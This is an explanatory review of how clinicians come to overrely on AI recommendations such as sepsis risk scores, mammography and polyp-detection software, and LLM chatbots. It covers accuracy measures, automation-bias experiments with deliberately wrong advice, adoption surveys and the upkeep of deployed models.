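# Clinician Overreliance on AI Recommendations and the Long-Term Cost of Maintaining Clinical AI

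## AI recommendations in clinical care

Artificial intelligence (AI) in clinical care is software that has learned patterns from large collections of medical data, such as scans, health records or text, and applies them to an individual patient. An *AI recommendation* is any output of such a system meant to inform a clinical decision, such as a mark on an X-ray, a risk score, a suggested diagnosis or a proposed treatment. Doctors have long used machines such as laboratory analysers, which supply a value for the clinician to interpret, but AI systems supply the interpretation itself. Sánchez (2026) draws this contrast in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI systems affect diagnosis, and concludes that researchers have to test the clinician and the model together, because an accurate model does not guarantee an accurate clinician.

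### Three kinds of tool

In routine mammography, an image reader is a program that compares a patient's X-ray images with patterns from earlier mammograms and marks any area that resembles cancer. The radiologist looks at the marked areas and decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. Colonoscopy software does much the same with live video, and the doctor doing the procedure decides what to remove. A few image readers are used without a specialist's review. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which a program screened for diabetic eye disease and no specialist checked its results at the point of care.

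A 71-year-old man is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. His electronic health record already contains his pulse, temperature, blood results and medications. A program uses these to estimate his chance of developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and updates the estimate as new results arrive. The nurse sees this risk score on a patient list and gets an alert if it passes a chosen cut-off. The nurse decides whether to call a doctor, who decides whether to start antibiotics. A risk score is harder to check than a mark on a mammogram because the clinician has no spot on an image to examine. Some systems list the values that raised the score, but the clinician still has to judge whether the score as a whole makes sense.

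Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that produce text. A family doctor whose patient has sore joints, a rash and months of tiredness can type those findings into an LLM assistant and get back a list of possible diagnoses or a paragraph on treatment. The doctor then decides what to test for and what to prescribe. OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, is the best-known American example. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, describes the chatbot's method as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches passages from a curated collection of medical sources, then writes an answer from them and cites them.

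LLMs also write drafts. In *ambient documentation*, software records the conversation between doctor and patient and turns it into a structured note, which the doctor corrects and signs. The next doctor to open the chart may act on that note, so an error in the draft can lead to the wrong treatment. Applied Radiology's *Stanford Tests AI Tool to Help Clinicians Explain Imaging and Lab Results* describes a Stanford tool inside the health record that drafts plain-language explanations of laboratory, imaging and pathology results for patients. Physicians can review and edit each draft before sending it.

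### How many clinicians use them

For hospitals, the best national figures come from a survey that the American Hospital Association ran from April to October 2025. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the answers of 2,203 hospitals and weighted them to represent the country. They found that 81% used AI of some kind. Generative AI, the kind that produces new text, had reached 77%, up from 32% a year earlier. By task, 73% of hospitals used ambient documentation, 70% predicted risks for inpatients, 55% used AI to help interpret images and 41% used it to recommend treatments. (For predictive AI as a whole, the article's table has 69% and its running text 66%. The lower number is also the share of hospitals using both predictive and generative AI, so it is probably a slip.)

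A hospital counts as a user in that survey even if only one department has the tool, so the percentages don't show how many clinicians see AI output on a given day. Surveys of physicians come closer to measuring that. When the American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026, 72% named at least one use of AI and another 9% were unsure which tools their practice offered. The survey report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), combines the two groups as 81% "awareness or use". The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, presents the 81% as the share of physicians who use AI in their practices, and that figure was widely repeated. The better figure for use is 72%, though it relies on volunteers' self-reports.

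Physicians mostly use AI for tasks other than diagnosis. In the same AMA survey, 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* and Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) both repeat an NBC News report that two-thirds of American doctors use OpenEvidence. According to the Boing Boing article, NBC got the figure from the company itself, which put the number at about 650,000 physicians.

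In October 2026, *JAMA* published a study by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues on use of the platform, which allows a rough check of the company's figures. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), 952,008 verified clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. That is about 94,000 fewer physicians than the company claimed in the spring, even though the study covers thirty months of use and runs to a later date. If 650,000 doctors are 65% of the profession, then 556,200 are about 56%.

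The study also reports 703,265 monthly active users by June 2026, but that total covers physician assistants and nurse practitioners as well as physicians, as Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* makes clear. It seems safe to write that more than half of American physicians have used OpenEvidence at some point. "Two-thirds use it" rests on the company's word. (The *JAMA* study is not fully independent either, since three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.)

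### Measuring accuracy in 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis score on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom later develop sepsis. The program sorts the patients into three bands and sends an alert only for the high band. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Score band | Average predicted risk | Patients | Developed sepsis | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (alert) | 60% | 150 | 60 | 90 |
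| Medium | 10% | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| Low | 2.5% | 600 | 15 | 585 |
| All | 13% | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. The hospital can move the cut-off to raise one, but this lowers the other. If the medium band also triggers alerts, sensitivity rises to 85%, specificity falls to 65%, and the nurses get 400 alerts instead of 150.

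To judge what an alert means for a patient, the nurse needs a third measure, the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis. Here it is 60 of 150, or 40%. This share depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the same program, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were used on 1,000 patients of whom only 10 develop sepsis, it would flag 6 of them along with 99 others, and fewer than 6% of its alerts would be correct.

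Cancer screening always works under this constraint. In an early analysis of MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI-supported mammogram reading that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support called back 2.2% of the women screened. About two in three of those called back, or 1.5% of all women screened, did not have cancer, even though specificity was 98.5% in the completed trial.

The *AUC* (short for "area under the curve") describes a score without reference to any cut-off. It is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the table, a sepsis patient in the high band outranks the 810 unaffected patients in the lower bands and ties with 90. Counting each tie as half, that patient wins 95% of comparisons. The same sum gives 77.5% for a sepsis patient in the medium band and 32.5% for one in the low band.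 Weighting each by its share of the sepsis patients gives

AUC = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.775 + 0.15 × 0.325 ≈ 0.81.

Sánchez cites an independent test in which a sepsis model used in hospitals had an AUC of 0.63, which is closer to guessing than to the invented score above.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. The medium and low bands in the table are well calibrated, but in the high band the program predicts a 60% risk and only 40% of patients develop sepsis. The AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the program displayed 40% for those patients, the AUC would still be 0.81. The difference matters to the doctor because a 60% chance of sepsis may justify a treatment that a 40% chance doesn't.

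It also matters whether an accuracy figure describes the AI alone or a process that includes clinicians. The sepsis model's 0.63 and the eye-screening program's 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity describe the AI alone. In the completed MASAI trial, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and both figures describe screening that included radiologists.

### Reliance, error and upkeep

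The system's errors in the table can also lead clinicians to make two kinds of mistake. Ninety patients set off an alert but never develop sepsis. A doctor who gives one of them antibiotics because of the alert makes a *commission error*, which means acting on a wrong recommendation. Forty patients develop sepsis with no alert. A nurse who overlooks one of them because no alert appeared makes an *omission error*, which means missing something because the system did not flag it.

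*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgment. Researchers usually look for it by showing clinicians advice that the researchers know is wrong. *Overreliance* is a broader term for following or depending on AI output more than its accuracy warrants, whatever the reason. For example, a doctor who doesn't know that a sepsis score has an AUC of 0.63, and treats it as though its AUC were 0.9, is overrelying on it even without automation bias.

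The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The rate at which clinicians agree with the tool doesn't measure this. If a program is right in 90 of 100 cases, a radiologist who rejects only the ten wrong recommendations has the same 90% agreement rate as one who rejects ten correct recommendations and accepts all the wrong ones.

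To rely on AI appropriately, clinicians need enough knowledge to check its advice, but they often consult it on the subjects they know least about. In the *JAMA* study, 35% to 88% of clinicians' questions to OpenEvidence fell outside their own field, depending on the specialty. A French-language commentary, *OpenEvidence* (2026), points out that doctors will find the answers to these questions hardest to verify. Long-term use might also erode clinicians' own knowledge. *Unaided performance* is how well a clinician does the task with the AI switched off, and *deskilling* is a decline in unaided performance caused by using the AI. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." This discomfort doesn't establish that clinicians have lost skill,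 but it is a reason to measure their unaided performance.

A deployed model can also become less accurate because of *drift*, which is change over time in patients, data or practice, even if nobody has touched the software. To find out whether accuracy has fallen, a hospital has to do *revalidation*, which means testing the model again on recent local data. *Upkeep* is all the recurring work after launch: monitoring, revalidation, updating, support and human checking. *Lifetime cost* is the cost of a system from first validation to withdrawal, including staff time. Richwine and colleagues found that 55% of hospitals with predictive AI used models they had developed themselves, and these hospitals have no vendor to share the upkeep of those models.

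It is uncertain how many hospitals evaluate or monitor their predictive AI after launch. Healthcare Dive, summarising a federal report, put the share at 79% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports 58.1% for the same year. The second figure may be lower because of stricter counting. For accuracy checks, at least, that analysis included only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models.

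Clinician reliance and model upkeep should be considered together because clinician review is the usual safeguard against model error. A radiologist checks the software's mark, or a doctor reads its draft, and overrules it when it is wrong. This works only if the clinician notices the error. Sánchez observes that clinicians can recognise an outright contradiction at the bedside, but that in the sepsis case routine use did not reveal the model's poor calibration across the whole group of patients. The invented table suggests why. Based on the displayed risk, a doctor who sees five high-band patients should expect three to develop sepsis but will typically find two, a difference too small for anyone to report as a fault. A hospital that does little monitoring therefore depends on clinicians to catch a kind of error they can hardly see one patient at a time, and the more they defer to the tool,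 the less warning the hospital gets. Their decisions also enter the health record, which supplies the data for the next revalidation.

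## How clinicians come to rely on AI advice

Clinicians can catch a model's errors only while they keep checking its output, and people tend to check a machine less as they get used to it. A radiologist's department, for example, might install a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In her first week with it, she reads every image herself before looking at the marks, then rechecks the image wherever she and the program disagree. She sees many false marks, but they are quick to dismiss, and as far as she knows the program hasn't missed a cancer. After a month or two, she looks at the marks first. By the end of the year, without ever having decided to rely on the program, she spends less time on images with no marks, and late on a busy afternoon the lack of a mark is her main reason for moving on.

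Her early confidence rests on less evidence than she thinks. In the early MASAI figures, screening with AI support found cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women, so she can expect about two cancers among her first 300 patients. Even a mediocre program that misses one cancer in five would catch both 64% of the time, so most radiologists who started with it would see no misses in their first 300 patients.

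No study described below followed the same clinicians from start to finish, so this account combines steps from different studies. In the closest to a first-hand account, which comes from cancer care, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 health professionals and one developer of medical AI for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*. They heard that clinicians may start out sceptical and anxious, and later become uneasy when the AI has *not* reviewed an exam. A few interviewees had noticed colleagues accepting results because it was easy to click and move on. One described a tendency "to just buy the AI's decision instead of trusting their own assessment". Much of this testimony is about other people, though, and 19 interviews can't establish how common the habit is.

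### The account from aviation research

Sánchez traces the idea of automation bias to research on aviation. Pilots in an automated cockpit must do whatever the automation doesn't do and also monitor the automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation *misuse* and linked it to failures of monitoring. They listed workload and the system's reliability and consistency among the things that affect how well people monitor it. Reliability might matter because operators stay alert when a system fails every hour, but after six months without a failure, each uneventful check makes the next feel more pointless.

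Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed two problems that had mostly been studied separately. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated task. Their review found it when people were multitasking and manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. Automation bias affects decisions, leading people to make errors of omission and commission when a decision aid is imperfect. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap because attention is central to both. For example, one nurse might not open a patient's chart because no sepsis alert has appeared. Another might open it but, already reassured by a low sepsis score, fail to register an abnormal blood result. Both would miss the patient's sepsis.

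They conclude, uncomfortably for hospitals, that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. In their model, both problems depend on the person, the situation and the automation. That is surely right, but the model is too broad to predict which clinicians will stop checking which tool.

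Doctors mostly make one decision after another with advice attached, whereas pilots supervise a process that runs continuously. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), which reviewed 40 studies selected from 890 papers, found that automation bias also occurred in single tasks, typically diagnostic ones where people had difficulty verifying the machine's answer. The prevailing view in human-factors research had been that the bias arises only when people multitask, which would rule it out for a radiologist reading one image. Only 6 of the 40 studies came from health care, and few reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition, so the review shows a pattern across a patchy literature rather than a measured effect.

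### The effort of checking

Some AI advice is easy to check. When prescribing software warns that a drug is unsafe for a patient with kidney disease, the doctor can look the drug up in a minute. A sepsis score is much harder to check. To find out whether a 60% risk is right for a patient on the surgical ward, the doctor has to examine him, read his chart and weigh the evidence, just as she would have done without the score. If she does that every time, the tool saves her no work. If the tool has usually been right, the obvious alternative is to accept its score.

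Accepting AI advice without checking it can look reasonable. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time and a proper check takes four minutes. The clinician then spends an average of 80 minutes checking for every error the tool makes. If half the checks fail to spot the error, catching one takes 160 minutes. That is too long to spend on a wrong billing code, but it may be well worth it for a missed case of sepsis. Even then, the clinician has to spend the time now to help a patient nobody can identify in advance.

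Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this kind of reasoning on people who were not clinicians. Overreliance rose when the researchers made the AI's explanations harder to understand, and fell when they offered a bigger bonus for doing the task properly. They concluded that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. This view is more hopeful than Parasuraman and Manzey's, because a hospital can make AI advice easier to check more readily than it can change how human attention works. It is unknown whether a doctor's sense of duty has the same effect as a cash bonus.

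*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) provides the most direct measurement of checking in a medical task. In the study, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed for invented patients on a simulated system. One drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient. The software flagged that drug in some scenarios, missed it and flagged a harmless one in others, and was off in the rest. The students could open a drug reference at any time, and the system logged how long they spent in it. The researchers had told the students that the alerts could be wrong and to believe the reference if the two disagreed.

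Students who used the reference spent 34% of their time in it with the software off, 18.2% with correct alerts, and 26.6% with incorrect alerts. Some of that drop is harmless, and even intended, because a quick look is enough to confirm a correct alert. But students also used the reference less when the alerts were wrong. Fewer of them opened the page on the dangerous drug when the software failed to flag it than when they had no software, which suggests that they relied on the alerts to decide where to look.

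Even among students who consulted the page contradicting a false alarm, 45.9% acted on the alarm, much as a nurse might open a chart without taking it in.

The students had no real patient at risk and had just been introduced to the software. The radiologist's trust grew over months, but the students checked less within a single session, after a video showed them one correct alert. A long run of correct outputs may therefore deepen reliance without being necessary to start it. Experimenters sometimes supply such a run on purpose. Sánchez describes a mammography experiment that opened with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility. Every reader saw the same ten, so the experiment can't show how much they mattered.

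The evidence on how much working clinicians check AI output is self-reported. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Of these, 56 used chatbots at least weekly to help with clinical documents, mostly letters and discharge summaries. They said they checked 70% of the output line by line, on average, before it went into the record. Almost two-thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care.

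Users who trusted the output more checked less of it (rank correlation −0.31), and users who had met a serious error checked more (74% of outputs, against 64% for those who hadn't). People who check more will also find more errors, so a single survey can't show whether trust reduces checking and meeting a serious error increases it. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that a skim may have been enough for some of the unchecked drafts.

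Checking a drafted summary takes nearly as much work as writing one. The doctor can see a wrong dose in the draft, but nothing in the text shows that a diagnosis is missing. To find the omission, the doctor has to go back through the patient's record, which is a large part of writing a summary. The Romanian users estimated that the chatbots saved them 26 minutes a day, and fully checking every draft would reduce that saving.

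### The experiments with 223 physicians

Even if nobody checks whether a tool works, clinicians might notice from their patients' outcomes that it is useless. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians an unusually good chance to notice. They recruited doctors through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and asked each of them to treat 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease called Lyndsay syndrome. They told the doctors that the drug was still under development, that nobody had yet proved it worked, and that an AI had classified the patients. Thirty patients were labelled "highly sensitive" to the drug and 30 "lowly sensitive".

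The patients appeared one at a time in random order. The doctor saw the label, chose whether to give the drug, and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the chance of recovery was the same in both groups. At the end, the doctor rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

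In the first experiment the drug did work, and equally well for everyone. In the second, with different doctors, it did nothing.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians analysed | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
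| Average rating, "highly sensitive" group | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "lowly sensitive" group | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, doctors' estimates of the drug's effectiveness were about right, on average, for the "lowly sensitive" group but too high for the other group. This error still harmed patients, because 44% of the "lowly sensitive" group did not receive a drug that would have helped them as much as the others. In the second experiment, doctors thought an ineffective drug helped both groups, especially the one for which the AI had recommended it.

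Vinas and colleagues also asked the first group how reliable the AI's classification was. The average answer was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". They dropped this question from the second experiment, so we don't know how the doctors who had been giving an ineffective drug would have rated the AI.

The doctors' own treatment choices made the AI's prediction look correct. At the average treatment rates, a doctor in the first experiment gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. About 19 patients in the "highly sensitive" group would then recover, against 14 in the other, so a rough tally would seem to confirm the prediction. To see the error, the doctor had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately among treated and untreated patients, but only about three "highly sensitive" patients had gone untreated.

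In the second experiment, about 21 patients in each group would recover overall, but the number who took the drug and recovered would be about 16 in the favoured group and 8 in the other. When a treatment and a recovery are both common, people tend to credit the treatment, an error psychologists call an *illusion of causality*. Chance does little to justify ratings of 47 and 68, because with about 35 treated patients and 25 untreated ones, chance alone would keep the two recovery rates within 24 points of each other 19 times in 20.

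The experiments, however, did not include doctors who saw the same labels from a human source or doctors who saw no labels, so the results can't show that the AI made any difference. An earlier version by the same team, with ordinary internet users and no explicit mention of AI, produced the same pattern, so doctors may defer to any official-looking classification.

These doctors had some grounds for deferring to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients and had no particular reason to doubt the system. Medicine also trains people to follow established classifications unless they have good reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that deference could be sensible in those conditions, but argue that the doctors' ratings, at least, should have followed the recoveries they had just watched. That seems right, especially for the second experiment,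 where doctors could believe the AI about who would benefit most without believing that the drug worked.

Ordinary practice seldom gives feedback as clear as this. If a doctor in the earlier sepsis example gives antibiotics to all 150 patients with an alert, the 90 who were never going to develop sepsis look like cases caught in time. A radiologist may also never hear about a cancer they overlooked on a mammogram, because it may surface a year or two later in another hospital. Unlike the volunteers, doctors know the disease and the patient, but that helps them more in spotting a single odd recommendation than in judging a tool's overall record.

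### Trust and delegation in polyp detection

Colonoscopy is a partial exception, because the doctor can often see at once that the software has marked a fold of bowel wall or debris. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies that count 26 or 27 false alerts per procedure, most of them brief. The researchers interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists at different career stages, all with direct experience of polyp-detection software, about how far they trusted it.

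The endoscopists' trust depended partly on whether the software finds polyps that matter and whether it fits into the flow of the procedure, which false alerts disrupt. It also depended on expected improvements, as some doctors were unimpressed by the current software but kept using it because they thought later versions would be better. Barkun and colleagues suspect that a few of them may also have wanted to avoid looking resistant to progress. If so, a hospital's usage figures will overstate how highly its doctors rate the tool.

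The study describes use of the software as delegation on a scale. At one end, the doctor takes an alert as the first evidence of a polyp. In the middle, the doctor searches as usual and keeps the software as a safety net. At the other end, the software is off or the doctor ignores it. Nobody in the study relied on it alone. Early-career doctors leaned on it most, often responding to every alert, even for tiny polyps that may not have mattered. Mid-career doctors had learned, after a period of adjustment, to ignore most false alerts. Most late-career doctors had stopped using it, though several of them tried it again every few months and were still not persuaded.

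So clinicians don't always come to accept a tool's advice by default as they gain experience with it. The late-career endoscopists moved away from the software as they used it, and they had good reason to, but they could judge it only by the errors they saw. A false alert is obvious within seconds, whereas a polyp that both the doctor and the software miss goes unnoticed. If trust follows visible errors, clinicians will abandon a tool that finds many polyps but raises many false alerts, and come to trust one that raises few but misses polyps. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 57 studies, includes reports of clinicians' trust dropping sharply after they saw an AI err, even when its overall performance was within the expected range.

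Thirteen people across three career stages is a very small group, and two of them were researchers who didn't fit the pattern. Career stage is also tangled up with age and training. Barkun and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Their suggestion that older doctors struggle with the alerts partly because of reduced mental agility goes beyond anything the interviews measured. (Whether experienced doctors make fewer errors when the advice is wrong is a separate question, which experiments have tested directly.)

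### Workload, time pressure and confidence

Few studies in medicine have directly tested whether clinicians check AI advice less when they are tired, busy or facing a complex task, and the best of them doesn't support the idea very well. The idea is still plausible. The abstract of a systematic review by Goddard and colleagues, reproduced by Ethical Psychology (2026), lists workload, task complexity and time constraint as influences on automation bias. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds the end of a shift.

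That test is the prescribing experiment with the 120 students. Some scenarios required three prescriptions, while others required eight and had more medical details to cross-check. The original design also included interruptions. Lyell and colleagues (2017) report in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that neither complexity nor interruptions affected the number of automation bias errors.

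Complexity did affect how thoroughly students checked. They spent 33.6% of their time in the drug reference in the short scenarios and 19.5% in the long ones. Given the median task times, that is roughly a minute of reading in both cases, for three drugs in the short scenarios and eight in the long ones. Students seem to have been willing to spend only a fixed amount of time checking, regardless of how many drugs there were.

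A further analysis of the same experiment found that students who made omission errors had experienced *lower* mental load than those who didn't. This is hard to reconcile with Lyell and Coiera's conclusion, from their review, that automation bias is associated with high load. It fits better with the idea that checking is an effort people can choose not to make: students who relied on the alerts had an easier time and missed more. But an interruption in a simulation is very different from a night shift with twenty patients, and none of the clinical experiments described here tested doctors under time pressure or when tired. The argument that time pressure and fatigue make clinicians rely more on AI still depends on research in other fields and on common sense.

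The evidence on the role of trust is mixed. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI influenced whether they accepted its advice. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, though, neither general attitudes to AI nor the reliability rating predicted how closely doctors followed the labels. Among the Romanian chatbot users, those who reported more trust also reported less checking. But nearly a third of the group's output went without a line-by-line check, even though average trust was only 44 out of 100 and 73% of users worried about factual errors.

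People can evidently doubt a tool and still rely on it, particularly when it saves them time. Confidence isn't a dependable sign of reliance either, since *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cautions that reliance can change while clinicians' stated confidence stays the same. A hospital that wants to know whether its staff still check the AI will learn more from logging what they open, as the prescribing researchers did, than from asking how much they trust it.

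## What clinicians do when the recommendation is wrong

Researchers test how far clinicians follow bad advice by giving them cases with known answers and attaching a recommendation to each, some of them deliberately wrong. The clinicians usually believe that the advice comes from a real product. If they do worse on the cases with wrong advice than they would have done alone, the advice has misled them.

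It is hard to know how clinicians would have done without the advice. Some researchers ask each clinician for an answer before the advice appears and again afterwards. Others also collect answers from clinicians who get no advice. The simplest design collects no unaided answers and compares answers given with right advice to answers given with wrong advice. This measures the difference between getting right and wrong advice, not the effect of wrong advice compared with none. Two of the best-known results below rely on this design.

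### Counting changed answers

When clinicians answer once before seeing the software's advice and again afterward, researchers can count the answers that change. A switch from right to wrong is a *negative consultation*, and a switch from wrong to right is a *positive consultation*. In the doctoral thesis *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) calls negative consultations the clearest measure of automation bias. A doctor who drops a right answer for a wrong one has usually been persuaded by the advice, whereas one who ends up with the same wrong answer as the software may have held it all along.

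In Goddard's thesis, 26 British general practitioners each answered 20 invented prescribing problems, saw a program's advice and then answered again. The advice was wrong 30% of the time. After seeing it, the doctors switched 13.1% of answers from wrong to right and 5.2% from right to wrong, which raised accuracy from 50.4% to 58.3%.

That 5.2% is small partly because it is a share of all 520 answers, including the 364 where the advice was right. If the 27 or so harmful switches all followed wrong advice, they make up 17% of the 156 answers where the advice was wrong. But a doctor can only abandon a right answer after starting with one. If doctors started out right on about half of those 156, they switched to a wrong answer in about 35% of those cases. An abstract could therefore report the same behaviour as 5%, 17% or 35%. The lowest figure measures the harm done by a tool that is wrong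 30% of the time. The highest measures how persuasive its wrong advice is, which is more useful for estimating the effect of a tool with a different error rate.

Goddard found four earlier studies that reported, mostly incidentally, how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after consulting a system. These "negative consultations" made up 6% to 11% of all cases. In one of the studies, clinicians using an information system improved from 29% to 50% correct, even though they went from right to wrong in 7% of cases. None of the four studies controlled for answers that people would have changed without the system.

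### The evidence from before machine learning

The most quoted number from this period comes from a 2012 systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, which reported that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The review included 74 of 13,821 papers, but the thesis shows that this figure rests on only four of them. In three, doctors read electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's mistaken interpretation. The fourth barely involved advice, since nurses looked for errors in drug orders that were either computer-generated or handwritten.

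Across the four studies, clinicians got 231 of 427 decisions (54%) wrong with the faulty computer output and 172 of 407 (42%) wrong without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). The faulty output added about 12 wrong decisions per 100 to the 42 that clinicians would have made without it. Without a control group, researchers would have attributed all 54 to the computer.

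Studies of older software that marked suspicious areas on scans gave mixed results. In some, wrong marks made readers miss more disease and raise more false alarms, while in others readers found more disease but also raised more false alarms. A few studies looked for automation bias and didn't find it. In one of those, readers found the software's false marks easy to dismiss because most fell on spots that a human reader would never have suspected, so errors that resemble human ones are probably more dangerous.

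The prescribing experiment with medical students measured omission and commission errors separately. The faulty software both missed a dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* gives the error rates.

| | Software off | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug (omission error) | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Withheld a safe drug (commission error) | 7% | 5% | 64% |

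Students who got wrong alerts did much worse than students with no software. The software raised commission errors by 57 percentage points, from 7% to 64%, and omission errors by 29 points, though omission errors were still more common. (The article calls these increases "56.9% more" and "28.7% more" errors, which understates the almost ninefold rise in commission errors.) A pharmacist rated one of the nine planted prescriptions as potentially lethal and five as serious.

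The reason the students missed so many dangerous drugs is less clear. The missing alert may have reassured them, or they may have stopped looking after fixing the supposed problem flagged by the false alert. The faulty software always made both mistakes in the same scenario, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Even when the alerts were correct, the students prescribed the dangerous drug in 8% of scenarios, sometimes overriding the warning because the patient was already taking that dose. Some students had trouble recognizing when the software was right, as well as when it was wrong.

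### Mammograms and eardrums

In the best-known experiment with supposed AI, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). BI-RADS is the standard scale for reporting breast images, and the category helps decide what happens to the patient next. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram themselves and presented it as an AI's through a convincing interface, with a heatmap (coloured shading over the parts of the image that supposedly mattered). The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

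| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America that lists the senior group's average experience as more than 15 years. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the suggested category when it was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the senior group. In a clinic, this error can send a healthy woman for more tests.

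The inexperienced radiologists were 80% accurate when the suggestion was right and 20% accurate when it was wrong, but this difference doesn't measure how much the wrong advice lowered their accuracy. Nobody in the experiment read a mammogram without a suggestion, so the 80% includes whatever help the right suggestions gave. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder or easier than the other 28.

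In a Swedish study, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 people, mostly doctors training in general practice, with some qualified GPs and medical students. For each photograph, participants had 30 seconds to choose between a normal eardrum, an acute infection, and fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities from an AI that one of the researchers had made up. The probabilities favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

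Participants were correct 83% of the time with right advice and 25% with wrong advice. That 58-point gap is almost as wide as the one among inexperienced radiologists, but here the participants' unaided answers show how much of it the advice caused. On the 18 photographs with right advice, accuracy was 67% without the AI, so the advice added 16 points. On the three with wrong advice, accuracy was 41% without the AI, so the advice took away 16 points. The remaining 26 points arose because those three photographs were harder. If the mammography experiment was similar, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by far less than 60 points, but there is no way to know without unaided readings.

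Hedman and colleagues also counted every combination of first answer, advice and final answer.

| First answer | AI suggestion | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 174 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 148 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 411 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 44 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 784 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 746 |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,848 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 284 |

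(The four rows with right advice add up to a final accuracy of 78%, while the article gives 83% elsewhere, so at least one of those counts is off. The four rows with wrong advice match the published percentages.)

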